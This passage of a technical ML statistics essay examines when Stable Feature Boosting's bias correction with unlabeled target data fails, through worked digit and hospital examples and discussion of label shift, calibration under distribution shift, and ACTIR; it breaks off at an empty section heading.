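In the two-coin counterexample, Example A.1 in *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier*, the coins are independent overall but not among cases with the same label. In the first world, if the label is 0 and one coin shows 1, the other must show 0. In Algorithm 1, the pseudo-label rate is 0.25 whatever $X_U$ shows, $e_1$ is 0.5 and $e_0$ is 0.833, so the correction returns the base rate, 0.25. The algorithm therefore makes no use of $X_U$ and keeps the stable predictor's accuracy of 75%, although the two coins together determine the label exactly. With a small change to the digit example,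 the same failure lowers accuracy.

### Two worlds with the same unlabeled data

In world A, the running example, color depends only on the label and indicates it correctly 90% of the time. In world B, color depends only on shape and indicates the same label as shape 70% of the time, whatever the true label is.

| | World A: color depends on the label | World B: color depends on shape |
|---|---|---|
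| Shape and color point to the same label | 70% | 70% |
| Shape is right | 75% | 75% |
| Color is right | 90% | 60% |
| Color is wrong when shape is wrong | 10% | 70% |
| Color is right when the two disagree | 75% | 25% |
| Accuracy after adaptation | 90% | 60% |

The developer can observe the first row and knows the second from the training domains. Both rows are the same in the two worlds, and so is the table of 1,600 images that Algorithm 1 uses. The algorithm therefore follows color whenever the two features disagree, in both worlds. This raises accuracy by 15 points in world A and lowers it by 15 points in world B.

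Adaptation harms the probabilities in world B even more than the decisions. When shape and color indicate the same label, the adapted predictor gives it a probability of 96.4%. The true probability is still 75%, because color copies shape and adds no information about the label. The log loss rises from 0.562 to 0.936, which is worse than the 0.693 from giving every image a probability of 50%.

Only labels or a further assumption can distinguish the two worlds. More unlabeled images or a better algorithm would not help, because any algorithm gets the same data in both worlds and so must treat the disagreements in the same way. If it follows color in a fraction $p$ of them and shape in the rest, its accuracy is $0.75 + 0.15p$ in world A and $0.75 - 0.15p$ in world B, so any gain in one world comes with an equal loss in the other.

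World B can also be constructed from any other unlabeled target data and stable predictor, by drawing each label with the probability the stable predictor assigns and ignoring the unstable feature. The unlabeled data stay exactly the same, and the stable predictor is already the best one available. So we cannot tell from an unlabeled sample alone, whatever its size, that an unstable feature would improve on the stable predictor.

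Economists face the same gap when one survey records variables $y$ and $x$, another records $x$ and $w$, and neither records all three. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) describes a common remedy, statistical matching, which uses the shared variable $x$ to build artificial complete records. Sims pointed out in 1972 that this assumes $y$ and $w$ are independent given $x$, an assumption the 2020 paper calls "strong and untestable". If $y$ is the label, $x$ is shape and $w$ is color, the assumption describes world B. For the table of 1,600 images, statistical matching would therefore give an estimate that color is right 60% of the time, and the bias correction would give 90%. Each estimate is correct under its own assumption about what the table doesn't determine.

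### What the data still determine

Without complementarity, color's accuracy in this example depends on one unknown number, the share $m$ of shape's mistakes that color repeats. Color is wrong on $0.25m$ of the images because it repeats a mistake of shape. It disagrees with shape on 30% of the images, and corrects a mistake in $0.25(1-m)$ of them, so it introduces a mistake of its own in the remaining $0.30 - 0.25(1-m)$. Adding the two kinds of mistake gives

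$$P(\text{color is right}) = 0.95 - 0.5m.$$

This is also $P(Y=1 \mid \text{green})$, because the labels and the colors are both balanced. It ranges from 0.45, if color repeats all of shape's mistakes, to 0.95, if it repeats none. Predicting from color is more accurate than predicting from shape if $m$ is below 40%, which is true in world A, where $m$ is 10%, but not in world B, where it is 70%.

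The bounds for individual combinations of features come from a method by Cross and Manski, which *Partial Identification of Individual-Level Parameters Using Aggregate Data in a Nonparametric Model* (2024) summarizes. Within each group, here the images with a given shape, the developer knows the frequency of each label and of each color, but not how often each label occurs with each color. The bounds are sharp, meaning that the known frequencies permit nothing narrower. For a green image whose shape suggests "5–9", the probability of "5–9" lies between 0.64 and 1. For a green image whose shape suggests "0–4", it lies between 0 and 0.83. The data therefore determine which label is more likely in the 70% of cases where the features agree, but not in the 30% where they disagree.

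A more accurate stable predictor narrows the range of possible accuracies for color. The range is twice as wide as shape's error rate, as long as the rate at which shape and color agree is between shape's error rate and its accuracy. If shape is right 95% of the time and color agrees with it on 86% of images, color must be right between 81% and 91% of the time, so it is less accurate than shape. The data can never establish that color is more accurate than shape, because a world like B always fits them.

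Auditors face this problem when they want to know whether an algorithm treats racial groups differently but have no record of race. They rely on proxies that appear in both the audited data and a second dataset that records race. *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination* (2019) proves that the disparities are not identifiable unless the proxies predict race or the outcomes perfectly, and derives the range of disparities compatible with the data. The range is narrow for very informative proxies, such as genetic ones. Assuming conditional independence would also narrow it, but according to the paper that assumption "may be too unrealistic in practice".

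### Warnings in the corrected probability

Some violations can be detected from the unlabeled data. If color is an exact copy of shape, every green image has $f_S = 0.75$, and the correction gives $(0.75 + 0.625 - 1)/0.25 = 1.5$. A probability can't exceed 1, so one of the premises must be false. If color is a weaker copy of shape, the correction can still give a valid probability, and the violation then goes undetected.

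| Share of images where color copies shape | Corrected probability of "5–9" for green | True probability | Accuracy after adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.70 | 0.55 | 75% |
| 65% | 0.80 | 0.575 | 57.5% |
| 70% | 0.90 | 0.60 | 60% |
| 75% | 1.00 | 0.625 | 62.5% |
| 80% | 1.10 | 0.65 | 65% |
| 100% | 1.50 | 0.75 | 75% |

The largest losses come without a warning. Up to 62.5%, the corrected probability is too low for color to outweigh shape, so the decisions don't change. Just above that point, accuracy drops by almost 19 points. A corrected value outside the permitted range would be a warning, but this only happens above 75%, where the loss is already shrinking because color and shape disagree less often. If color is an exact copy of shape, no decisions change, but the predictor gives each one a probability of 100%.

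Step 5 of Algorithm 1 clips 1.5 to 1, which removes the warning. It would be easy to record the values before clipping. Chance alone can push a value slightly above 1, but with 800 green images the sampling error of the corrected value is only about 0.03, so chance could not explain 1.5 and probably wouldn't explain 1.1.

A stable feature with more than two values allows a stricter check. Complementarity implies that the distribution of $X_S$ among green images is a mixture of its distributions in the two classes, which the developer can calculate from the stable predictor. Suppose a third of the images have a clear "5–9" shape ($f_S = 0.9$), a third have a clear "0–4" shape ($f_S = 0.1$), and a third are unclear ($f_S = 0.5$). Unclear images then make up a third of each class, so under complementarity they must also make up a third of the green images and a third of the red ones. If 45%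 of the green images are unclear, the developer can conclude without any labels that complementarity fails. Algorithm 1 does not include this check, because it uses only averages of $f_S$ and its square. Passing the check proves little, though, because any data that satisfy complementarity also fit a world like B.

### The argument that bias correction usually helps

Eastwood and colleagues are aware that complementarity may fail. SFB did well on a synthetic dataset that violates it and on real images where they had no reason to expect it to hold. In Appendix I, they offer an explanation that compares two classifiers using $X_U$ alone. The naive one predicts label 1 when the pseudo-label rate exceeds one half, and the corrected one does so when the bias-corrected probability exceeds one half. They acknowledge that they have no rigorous proof, but argue that the corrected classifier should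 usually agree more often with the best classifier based on $X_U$.

Proposition I.1 makes the comparison precise. Its definition of the corrected classifier has $\epsilon_0 - \epsilon_1$ in the numerator where the theorem has $\epsilon_0 - 1$, which looks like a misprint, because only the theorem's formula leads to the stated result. Let $e_0(u)$ and $e_1(u)$ be the accuracies of the pseudo-labels among cases with $X_U = u$, and $e_0$ and $e_1$ the overall accuracies. Without complementarity these can differ, and with $q(u) = P(Y=1 \mid X_U = u)$ the pseudo-label rate is

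$$P(\hat Y = 1 \mid u) = \big(e_0(u) + e_1(u) - 1\big)\,q(u) + 1 - e_0(u).$$

The corrected probability exceeds one half when this rate exceeds $\tfrac12 - \tfrac12(e_0 - e_1)$. Substituting and rearranging, the corrected classifier predicts label 1 when

$$q(u) - \tfrac12 > t(u), \qquad t(u) = \frac{\big(e_0(u) - e_1(u)\big) - (e_0 - e_1)}{2\big(e_0(u) + e_1(u) - 1\big)},$$

provided the denominator is positive. The naive classifier has the same rule without the term $(e_0 - e_1)$. The best classifier has a threshold of zero.

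According to the proposition, the probability that the corrected classifier disagrees with the best one equals the probability that $|q(u) - \tfrac12| \le |t(u)|$, but this is only an upper bound. The two classifiers disagree only when $q(u) - \tfrac12$ lies between zero and $t(u)$, so it must also have the same sign as $t(u)$. In World B, the pseudo-labels for green images are right on 53.1% of class 0 and 68.8% of class 1, so $t$ is $-0.36$, while $q - \tfrac12$ is $+0.10$. Red images have the same values with the signs reversed. The proposition therefore gives a disagreement of 100%, but the real disagreement is zero.

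Even the upper bound requires $e_0(u) + e_1(u) > 1$ for every $u$. Suppose $e_0 = e_1$ overall, but both accuracies are 40% for some value of $X_U$. Then $t(u)$ is zero and the formula counts no disagreement, although the corrected classifier always picks the less likely label at that value. The appendix also makes a smaller error by writing the overall $e_1$ as the average of $e_1(u)$ over all cases instead of over the cases in class 1. In world B, the average is 0.625 over class 1 and 0.609 over all cases.

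None of this refutes the informal argument that subtracting the average of $e_0(u) - e_1(u)$ usually brings the difference closer to zero. That seems plausible if the pseudo-labels favor the same class across all kinds of cases, as in the clinic where 70% of patients had the disease. It is less convincing if the bias is concentrated in a subgroup. If the difference is zero for 80% of cases and 0.5 for the rest, the average is 0.1, and subtracting it moves the threshold away from the right place for that 80%.

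The more serious problem is that the argument concerns only the classifier based on $X_U$ alone. In world B that classifier is already as good as it can be, with or without the correction, because green indicates "5–9" with a probability of 0.60. The uncorrected estimate of 0.60 is the true probability there, since a pseudo-label and a true label drawn from the same shape are equally likely to be "5–9" whatever the color. The algorithm loses 15 points when it combines color with shape, because color outweighs shape only after the correction. Without the correction, accuracy would have stayed at 75%. So the correction makes the method work in world A but causes the loss in world B, and Proposition I.1 does not cover that loss.

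### Where shared errors come from

Noisy copies are common wherever people act on the stable feature. If nurses add a warning tag to a patient's record when they notice a certain symptom, the tag depends on the symptom and not the disease. It therefore repeats the symptom's errors in predicting the disease, though it may look like independent evidence in the data.

Image quality is a less obvious cause of shared errors. Suppose half the scans in a hospital are blurred, and nobody has recorded which. The stable feature is right on 95% of sharp scans and 55% of blurred ones, which averages to 75%. The unstable feature is right on 85% and 55%, which averages to 70%. Their errors are independent given the label and the quality of the scan. But because blur makes both features less reliable, both are wrong on 10.5% of all scans, rather than the 7.5% expected if their errors were independent given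 the label alone. If the stable predictor outputs a probability of either 0.75 or 0.25 for every scan, the bias correction overestimates the unstable feature's accuracy as 82%. The combined predictor then follows the unstable feature whenever the two disagree, and accuracy falls from 75% to 70%.

Hard cases can have the same effect, for instance when an early stage of a disease shows only faintly in every feature. So can an unrecorded subgroup, such as patients whose medication masks two symptoms at once. All of these make the features wrong on the same cases, so the features agree more often, and the algorithm attributes the extra agreement to the label.

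For two balanced classes that the features predict equally well, the size of the mistake has a simple form. If the stable feature has accuracy $a$, and both features are wrong on a share of cases that exceeds the share expected under independence by $\kappa$, the corrected probability is too high by

$$\frac{2\kappa}{2a - 1}.$$

In the hospital example, $\kappa$ is 0.03 and the correction overshoots by 0.12. If the stable predictor is right only 55% of the time, an excess of one percentage point in joint mistakes shifts the corrected probability by 0.20.

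Measuring the shared cause helps. If the hospital records which scans are blurred, the developer can run the algorithm separately on sharp and blurred scans. If the stable predictor is calibrated within each group and there is enough data, the algorithm recovers the correct figures of 85% and 55%, and the combined predictor no longer loses accuracy. This only works for causes that someone has thought of, and the estimate for blurred scans would need a very large sample.

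### Weaker conditions

Eastwood and colleagues leave it to future work to find a weaker condition than complementarity. For the related problem of co-training, *Co-Training and Expansion* (Balcan, Blum and Yang, 2004) had already replaced independence with a much milder requirement. Its algorithm keeps a set of examples it is confident about in each view, $S_1$ and $S_2$, and uses the confident view to train the other. The positive examples are $\varepsilon$-expanding if, for any such pair of sets, the probability that exactly one view is confident is at least $\varepsilon$ times the smaller of the probabilities that both are and that neither is. This means there must always be some examples on which one view can help train the other.

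Views can expand even if they are strongly dependent. In one of the paper's examples, the data in each view form clusters, and each positive cluster in the first view is linked to only three clusters in the second. Under independence, it would be linked to all the positive clusters. A few labels can still spread over several rounds if the links form a well-connected network. *Theoretical Foundation of Co-Training and Disagreement-Based Algorithms* (2017) showed that expansion satisfies its own condition for successful co-training, whereas independence guarantees that condition only in the earlier rounds.

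In exchange, the learners must never be confident and wrong. Each view must also determine the label completely, as in Blum and Mitchell's theorem, so the result does not cover the digit example either. Balcan and colleagues also analyze imperfect views heuristically. If the views disagree on even a small share of examples, the confident sets at first grow mostly in the right class, but after covering most of it they keep growing into the wrong one. Their simulations used noise rates of up to 10%.

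*Classification with Asymmetric Label Noise* (2013) instead allows imperfect views but still assumes they are independent given the label. It also assumes that neither class's feature distribution is a mixture containing the other's. Reusing unstable features would require dropping both the perfect-view and independence assumptions. The two worlds show that unlabeled data cannot support this unless something else replaces those assumptions.

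*Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) comes closer to the setting of a weak teacher and a better student. Its result generalizes Blum and Mitchell's theorem and allows dependent views. It requires that examples with wrong pseudo-labels have many neighbors with correct ones, and that the student usually gives neighbors the same label. A student that reproduces one of the teacher's mistakes then has to get many correctly labeled neighbors wrong, which raises its training error. The student improves on the teacher when it cannot fit the teacher's mistakes without making these additional errors.

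This intuition fits the two worlds well. In world A, a classifier that follows color repeats 10% of the mistakes made by one that follows shape, and in world B it repeats 70%. But the formal result assumes that the input determines the true label, which isn't the case in Colored MNIST because some labels are flipped at random. Lang and colleagues also prove that their condition can be checked with finite data, but the check requires true labels to identify the examples the teacher gets wrong. A developer who has some true labels in the target domain can compare the two worlds directly.

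Two theoretical papers explain other ways a student can beat its teacher. Moniri and Hassani (2025), in *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, attribute the improvement to better regularization (a penalty on complicated solutions), a penalty that suits the task better, or pre-training that gives the student features the teacher lacks. Oh, Song and Yun (2025), in *From Linear to Nonlinear*, show that with abundant data a student can correct its teacher's labels early in training, and observe that training for too long can undo the gain. In these results, the student's own structure or earlier training supplies what the pseudo-labels lack, but a classifier fitted to two colors has no such structure or earlier training.

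*Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) is the closest in subject. When unlabeled data are plentiful, the error in the student's model grows with the number of dimensions in which the student picks up group features from the teacher, so the student again inherits mistakes through shared features. The paper's theorem shows that one part of the student's error is no larger than the teacher's when the labeled and unlabeled data have the same mix of groups, but a new domain usually changes that mix. None of these results can replace complementarity in Theorem 4.4.

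A more modest way to weaken the premise is to assume a limit on the dependence instead of assuming that there is none. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* describes how Manski and Pepper did this in a 2018 study of laws on carrying concealed handguns. They let certain effects vary across states and years within stated limits, instead of assuming them constant, and reported how the conclusions changed as the limits widened. A developer can similarly set a limit on the share of shape's mistakes that color repeats. A developer who has reason to think that this share is at most 30% can conclude that color is right on at least 80% of the images, and can use it. If the developer can only rule out shares above 50%, color may be right on as few as 70%, and following it could lower accuracy by five points.

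## When the stable predictor is not stable or not calibrated

Algorithm 1 uses the stable predictor to produce the pseudo-labels, calculate their accuracies and combine the two predictions. Each step assumes that $f_S$ equals the true $P(Y \mid X_S)$ in the target domain. This assumption fails if the relation between $X_S$ and the label has changed, or if the developer never estimated it accurately. *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* calls the need for a stable and calibrated predictor perhaps the greatest practical challenge for Stable Feature Boosting (SFB), the full method that includes Algorithm 1.

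### Causes and effects of the label

The causal structures described earlier come from Proposition D.2 of that paper. Besides the three premises, the proposition requires $X_U$ to be unstable and to carry information about the label that $X_S$ lacks, because otherwise there would be little reason to adapt. We can illustrate the three types of stable feature with lung infection as the label.

| Stable feature | Example | Why it is stable |
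|---|---|---|
| Cause of the label | Smoking | Domains may differ in how many people smoke, but not in what smoking does to the lungs |
| Effect of the label that the domain does not influence | Fever | The infection produces fever equally often everywhere |
| Another cause of such an effect | A recent vaccination, which can also cause fever | It helps to interpret the fever, in the same way everywhere |

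The unstable feature $X_U$ must be an effect of the label, because every alternative either violates complementarity or makes the stable feature $X_S$ unstable. If $X_U$ and $X_S$ were both causes of the label, infected patients without one cause would be more likely to have the other, so the features would be dependent given the label and complementarity would fail. It would also fail if $X_U$ were another cause of a stable effect, as vaccination is of fever. In the remaining case, $X_U$ causes the label and the label causes $X_S$. The relation between $X_U$ and the label could then change only if the domain influenced the label directly, which would make $X_S$ unstable too.

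An effect of the label is only stable on its own if the label is equally common in every domain. If one hospital has older patients and the infection is more common among them, a fever there is more likely to mean infection. Age and fever together are still stable, because age accounts for the difference. (Taken literally, the proposition excludes fever in this case, since the domain influences it through age and infection, but the pair meets all the listed conditions.)

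The danger is greatest when every available feature is an effect of the label, as in diagnosis from symptoms. *Invariant and Transportable Representations for Anti-Causal Domain Shifts* (2022) studies this "anti-causal" setting. In its model, a hidden factor influences both the label and a nuisance factor, such as the background of an image, and only the distribution of the hidden factor differs between domains. This difference can also change the label frequencies. Jiang and Veitch note that if the label frequencies are the same in all domains, the best invariant predictor from one domain is the best in all of them.

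Eastwood and colleagues list the anti-causal setting as a special case of their own. Complementarity does always hold in Jiang and Veitch's model, but stability holds only when the label frequencies don't change. Such a change matters less for ACTIR than for Algorithm 1, because ACTIR can use target labels to correct for the new frequencies, while Algorithm 1 has no target labels.

### What a change in the base rate does

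Suppose a developer trains on hospitals where half of the patients have a disease. The disease causes a symptom ($X_S$), which is present in 75% of patients with the disease and 25% of those without. The stable predictor therefore outputs 0.75 when the symptom is present and 0.25 when it is absent. In the target hospital, 20% of patients have the disease. A blood marker ($X_U$), whose measurement varies between laboratories, is correct there for 90% of patients with the disease and 90% of those without. Its errors are independent of the symptom's errors given disease status.

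The symptom still appears in 75% of patients with the disease and 25% of the others, so it now occurs in $0.2 \times 0.75 + 0.8 \times 0.25 = 0.35$ of all patients. Only $0.15/0.35 = 0.43$ of patients with the symptom now have the disease, but the stable predictor still gives them a probability of 0.75.

Algorithm 1 takes 0.425, the average output of the stable predictor, as the share of patients with the disease. It calculates pseudo-label accuracies of $e_1 = 0.559$ and $e_0 = 0.674$. Patients with a positive marker receive the pseudo-label "disease" at a rate of 0.548, so the corrected probability is

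$$\frac{0.548 + 0.674 - 1}{0.559 + 0.674 - 1} \approx 0.95.$$

The true probability is $0.18/0.26 = 0.69$. Combining the two features makes the error worse:

| Symptom | Marker | Share of patients | Reported probability of disease | True probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present | Positive | 15.5% | 0.99 | 0.87 |
| Absent | Positive | 10.5% | 0.90 | 0.43 |
| Present | Negative | 19.5% | 0.56 | 0.08 |
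| Absent | Negative | 54.5% | 0.12 | 0.01 |

The decisions in the two middle rows are wrong. The adapted predictor is right for 73.5% of patients, compared with 75% for the unadapted stable predictor and 80% for calling everyone healthy. The best classifier that uses both features would score 91.5%.

All the corrected probabilities lie between 0 and 1, so recording the values before clipping would not reveal the problem. Nor does the harm grow gradually as the disease becomes rarer:

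| Share of patients with the disease | Reported probability given a positive marker | True probability | Accuracy after adaptation | Best possible accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.90 | 0.90 | 90% | 90% |
| 30% | 0.96 | 0.79 | 90% | 90% |
| 20% | 0.95 | 0.69 | 73.5% | 91.5% |
| 10% | 0.86 | 0.50 | 70.5% | 94.5% |

As long as the share stays above about 26%, only the algorithm's probabilities are wrong. Just below that, it starts to diagnose everyone who has the symptom but tests negative for the marker, and accuracy drops by about 15 points.

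This problem may not be visible in the training domains. If half the patients in every training hospital have the disease, the probability of disease given the symptom is 0.75 in all of them, and the symptom passes any test of stability. Colored MNIST has balanced labels in all its domains, so good results there don't show that a method can handle a changing base rate.

### Recovering the base rate

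The unlabeled target data contain enough information for a repair if the developer knows that the symptom is an effect of the disease. The symptom's frequency in each class then stays the same, and only the share $r$ of patients with the disease is unknown. Since 35% of target patients have the symptom,

$$0.35 = 0.75\,r + 0.25\,(1-r), \qquad \text{so } r = 0.2.$$

The developer next multiplies the odds from the stable predictor by the ratio of the new base odds to the old, here $0.25/1$. This turns 0.75 into 0.43 and 0.25 into 0.08, the correct values for the target hospital. Algorithm 1 then gives 0.69 for a positive marker, and the combined predictor reaches 91.5%.

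This repair comes from research on label shift, where the frequencies of the labels change but the distribution of the features given the label does not. Covariate shift is the opposite assumption, that the distribution of the features changes but the distribution of the label given the features does not. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) describes a pneumonia classifier trained when 0.1% of patients had the disease and still in use during an outbreak. If the rate rose to 5%, an X-ray that used to indicate a 10% probability of pneumonia would indicate about 85%.

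Their method measures on labeled training data how often the classifier gives each prediction for each true class. It then finds the label frequencies that would produce the mix of predictions in the target domain. With $\hat y$ for the prediction,

$$P_{\text{target}}(\hat y) = \sum_y P_{\text{train}}(\hat y \mid y)\, P_{\text{target}}(y).$$

For two classes, this is the bias correction applied to the whole target sample instead of to the cases with one value of $X_U$. Lipton and colleagues measure the error rates in training and assume that they stay the same, whereas Algorithm 1 calculates them from the stable predictor's probabilities, on the assumption that these are still correct in the target.

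Estimating the label frequencies requires the distribution of features given the label to stay the same, every target class to occur in training, and the matrix of error rates to be invertible. It works even if the classifier is biased or badly calibrated. But the next step, adjusting the odds, still requires a predictor that was calibrated in training.

An older method, from *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities* (Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, 2002), works directly with the probabilities. It starts with the class frequencies in the training data, adjusts each case's probabilities to those frequencies, averages the results to get new frequencies, and repeats until the frequencies stop changing. In the hospital example, the estimated share with the disease goes from 0.50 to 0.425, 0.370 and 0.329, and eventually to 0.20.

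Zhang, Batista and Kanhere (2026), in *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update*, report that this iterative method outperformed approaches based on error rates in earlier comparisons, provided that the predictions were first calibrated well. It converges to the true class proportions only if the probability of every class is correct for every case. Their own method, which needs less strict calibration, counts the predicted labels of the most confident cases, then goes through the remaining cases in order of confidence and adjusts each prediction to the running count. In their experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs, it consistently beat the iterative method. But it assumes that most predictions are confident and that the confident ones are almost always right, which is not true of a symptom that is right 75% of the time.

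Test-Time Label-Shift Adaptation (TTLSA) extends the idea by re-estimating how often each combination of label and nuisance factor occurs.

### The repair needs the causal direction

The hospital's unlabeled data also fit a different explanation. Suppose $X_S$ is a risk factor that causes the disease, and it is present in 35% of the target hospital's patients instead of 50%. The probability of disease given the risk factor is still 0.75, and 42.5% of patients have the disease. To produce the same table of symptom and marker frequencies, the marker would have to be positive for 58% of patients with the disease and 2% of the others. Under this explanation, Algorithm 1 is correct without the repair.

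| | $X_S$ is an effect of the disease | $X_S$ is a cause of the disease |
|---|---|---|
| Share of patients with the disease | 20% | 42.5% |
| Accuracy of the stable predictor alone | 75% | 75% |
| Accuracy after adaptation without the repair | 73.5% | 83.5% |
| Accuracy after adaptation with the repair | 91.5% | 72.6% |

Applying the repair when $X_S$ is a cause of the disease does about as much harm as omitting it when $X_S$ is an effect. Either mistake makes adaptation slightly worse than using the stable predictor alone. The developer therefore has to learn the causal direction some other way, often from medical knowledge. Comparing the training domains can also help if the disease is more common in some than in others. The probability of disease given $X_S$ stays constant across domains if $X_S$ is a cause, and the frequency of $X_S$ given the disease stays constant if it is an effect.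 If the base rate is the same in every domain, both quantities may be constant, and the developer then can't determine the direction from this comparison.

Lipton and colleagues suggest a partial test for label shift. After estimating the new label frequencies, the developer reweights the training data to match them and checks whether the features are then distributed as in the target. A single binary symptom always passes because the estimate of $r$ makes its frequency match, but a predictor with more possible outputs can fail. In the earlier digit example, a third of the images in each class have an unclear shape, so changing the label frequencies can't alter that proportion. If half of the target images are unclear, label shift alone can't explain the data.

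They also warn that neither label shift nor covariate shift holds when an unobserved variable affects both the features and the label. Reddy and colleagues suspect this kind of hidden confounding in tables of personal data. Label shift may still be a usable approximation there, but it isn't guaranteed to be.

The repair can do harm even when the causal direction is right, because the estimated base rate contains sampling error. In the hospital example, with 100 target patients and an unchanged base rate of 50%, the estimate of $r$ would typically be off by about 10 percentage points. When label frequencies change only occasionally, Lipton and colleagues propose testing for a change first and correcting only if one is likely.

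### What overconfidence does to the correction

A predictor can also give wrong probabilities even when the true relation between $X_S$ and the label has not changed. Neural networks often give probabilities that are too extreme. In the digit example, shape predicts the label correctly 75% of the time, but an overconfident predictor might output 0.9 and 0.1 instead of 0.75 and 0.25.

Its decisions would not change, but the calculated pseudo-label accuracies would both rise from 0.625 to 0.82. Green images would get the pseudo-label "5–9" at a rate of 0.66, and the correction would give $(0.66 + 0.82 - 1)/0.64 = 0.75$ instead of the true 0.90. If shape were really right 90% of the time, color would have to be wrong in most of their frequent disagreements. When the features disagree, the algorithm compares odds of 9 to 1 for shape with 3 to 1 for color, so it always follows shape, and accuracy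 stays at 75% instead of rising to 90%.

More generally, if the stable predictor outputs $c$ or $1-c$ and shape and color agree on 70% of the images, the corrected accuracy of color is

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{0.70 - 0.50}{2c - 1}.$$

This falls below $c$ once $c$ exceeds about 0.82. Overconfidence of seven percentage points is therefore enough to cancel the whole gain in accuracy.

Underconfidence has the opposite effect and can be worse. Suppose color is right only 60% of the time, so that it agrees with shape on 55% of the images, and the stable predictor outputs 0.6 and 0.4. The correction then estimates color's accuracy at 75%, so the algorithm follows color whenever the two disagree. Accuracy drops from the 75% that shape achieves alone to color's actual 60%. Making the stable predictor more cautious is therefore not a safe default.

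### Why calibration in training may not carry over

Temperature scaling is the usual remedy for overconfidence, and Eastwood and colleagues apply it to the stable predictor. It divides the log-odds by a constant $T$, chosen to minimize the log loss on held-out labeled data. In the digit example, $T = 2$ turns 0.9 into 0.75 and 0.1 into 0.25. Temperature scaling does not change the stable predictor's decisions, but it improves adaptation on Colored MNIST.

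Temperature scaling cannot correct for a change in the base rate. A new base rate adds the same constant to all the log-odds, while a temperature scales them toward or away from zero. In the hospital example, both of the stable predictor's outputs have to fall, and no value of $T$ lowers both.

The temperature also has to be fitted on the training domains, because that is where there are labels. A predictor can be calibrated on average in those domains while being overconfident for some inputs and underconfident for others. The earlier predictor was right on 95% of sharp scans and 55% of blurred ones, but was 75% confident on both. It looks perfectly calibrated when half the scans are sharp, but in a hospital where 80% are blurred, it is right only 63% of the time. If it took sharpness into account and was 95% confident on sharp scans and 55% confident on blurred ones, it would stay calibrated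 in that hospital.

Calibration often gets worse in new domains. *Expectation Consistency Loss* (2026) reports this for models that were well calibrated on their training domains. When digit classifiers were moved from two datasets to MNIST, their expected calibration error (ECE), an average gap between confidence and accuracy, rose from about 1.5 to 16.2 percentage points. If most of that gap were overconfidence, it would more than cancel the gain in the running example. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) cites earlier work by Ovadia and colleagues in which calibration got worse under shift even where accuracy partly held up.

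Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, ran the broadest of these comparisons. They trained 420 models on eight tasks with real shifts, such as new scanners, hospitals and locations. Methods designed for calibration under shift were not consistently better than simple ones. Single models improved most when the calibration data also included images unrelated to the task, in this case photographs of textures. Adding about 10% as many of these as there were ordinary calibration images worked well. With this addition, plain temperature scaling did at least as well as a specialized method. Models fine-tuned from large pre-trained ones were better calibrated throughout. So were ensembles, which average several models, although adding the unrelated images often made ensembles worse.

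These results are only moderately encouraging for reusing unstable features. On several datasets, the methods that improved calibration under shift made it worse on data resembling the training domains. A developer who doesn't know how far the target has shifted therefore can't tell which setting to choose, and an error in either direction distorts the bias correction. ECE is also a weaker standard than Algorithm 1 needs, because it covers only the probability of the predicted class and averages over many cases.

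A predictor can be perfectly calibrated without being useful. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026), which audits language models that grade answers, ranks ECE below scores that also reward informative predictions, because a predictor that gives every case the base rate could score well on ECE alone. Such a predictor would make the denominator of the bias correction zero. The paper also tests covariate shift and label shift as separate hypotheses, because the failure of one correction does not show which assumption was wrong.

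The confidence can be corrected without target labels, but only with an estimate of the accuracy in the target. *When does distribution shift break graph neural networks calibration?* (2026) derives such a correction for networks that classify the nodes of a graph, and acknowledges that the correction is only as reliable as the label-free accuracy estimate it uses. In the digit example, that estimate would have to distinguish a shape predictor with 75% accuracy from one with 90% accuracy. If color's accuracy is also unknown, the unlabeled images fit both.

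## Learning to separate stable from unstable features

Theorem 4.4 assumes that $X_S$ and $X_U$ are given. This is realistic for a table where a doctor can point to the columns for smoking and for a blood marker, but no single pixel in an image is "shape" or "color". A network instead has to learn two functions of the input, $\Phi_S(X)$ and $\Phi_U(X)$, from the labeled training domains, and adaptation can fail if it separates the stable and unstable features badly.

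### An invariant predictor plus a correction

Jiang and Veitch designed ACTIR for the anti-causal setting described earlier, where the label and a nuisance factor $Z$, such as the background of a photograph, both influence the input. They split the input into a part that would stay the same if someone changed only $Z$, and a part that would change. In a photograph of a cow on grass, the cow belongs to the first part and the grass to the second. They also assume that the first part doesn't influence the second, so replacing the cow wouldn't change the grass.

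ACTIR's prediction for domain $e$, in log-odds, is

$$f^e(X) = g(X) + M^e h(X).$$

The invariant predictor $g$ is the same in every domain and should use only the cow. The representation $h$ should use only the grass, and the weights $M^e$ give its relation to the label in domain $e$. Because this correction is linear, a few labeled examples from a new domain can be enough to fit it. Jiang and Veitch fine-tuned the last linear layer of the network in their experiments.

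Training relies on two conditions, neither of which requires observing $Z$ or knowing what it is. First, the sum $g + M^e h$ must predict as well as possible in each training domain, although only $M^e$ can vary between domains. Second, $g$ and $h$ must be independent given the label, which Jiang and Veitch prove follows from their causal model.

Independence alone does not determine which part is stable, because $g$ and $h$ would be just as independent given the label if $g$ used color and $h$ used shape. But color is right 95% of the time in one domain and 70% in the other, so no fixed weight on color is best in both. A model with the roles swapped could vary only its weight on shape, so it would not fit both domains. If color were equally reliable in both, the swapped model would fit them perfectly.

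Conditional independence is hard to measure, so ACTIR penalizes the size of a simpler quantity:

$$C_{\text{cond}} = \mathbb{E}\big[\,g\,(h - \mathbb{E}[h \mid Y])\,\big].$$

This is the covariance of $g$ and $h$ within each class, averaged over the classes. It is zero if they are independent given the label, but it can also be zero if they are dependent. Covariance does not detect some nonlinear relations. For example, if $g$ is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability and $h = g^2$, their covariance is zero although $g$ determines $h$. A positive covariance in one class can also cancel a negative one in another. Jiang and Veitch acknowledge that even exact conditional independence would not guarantee that $g$ and $h$ use the right parts of the input.

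### ACTIR's experiments

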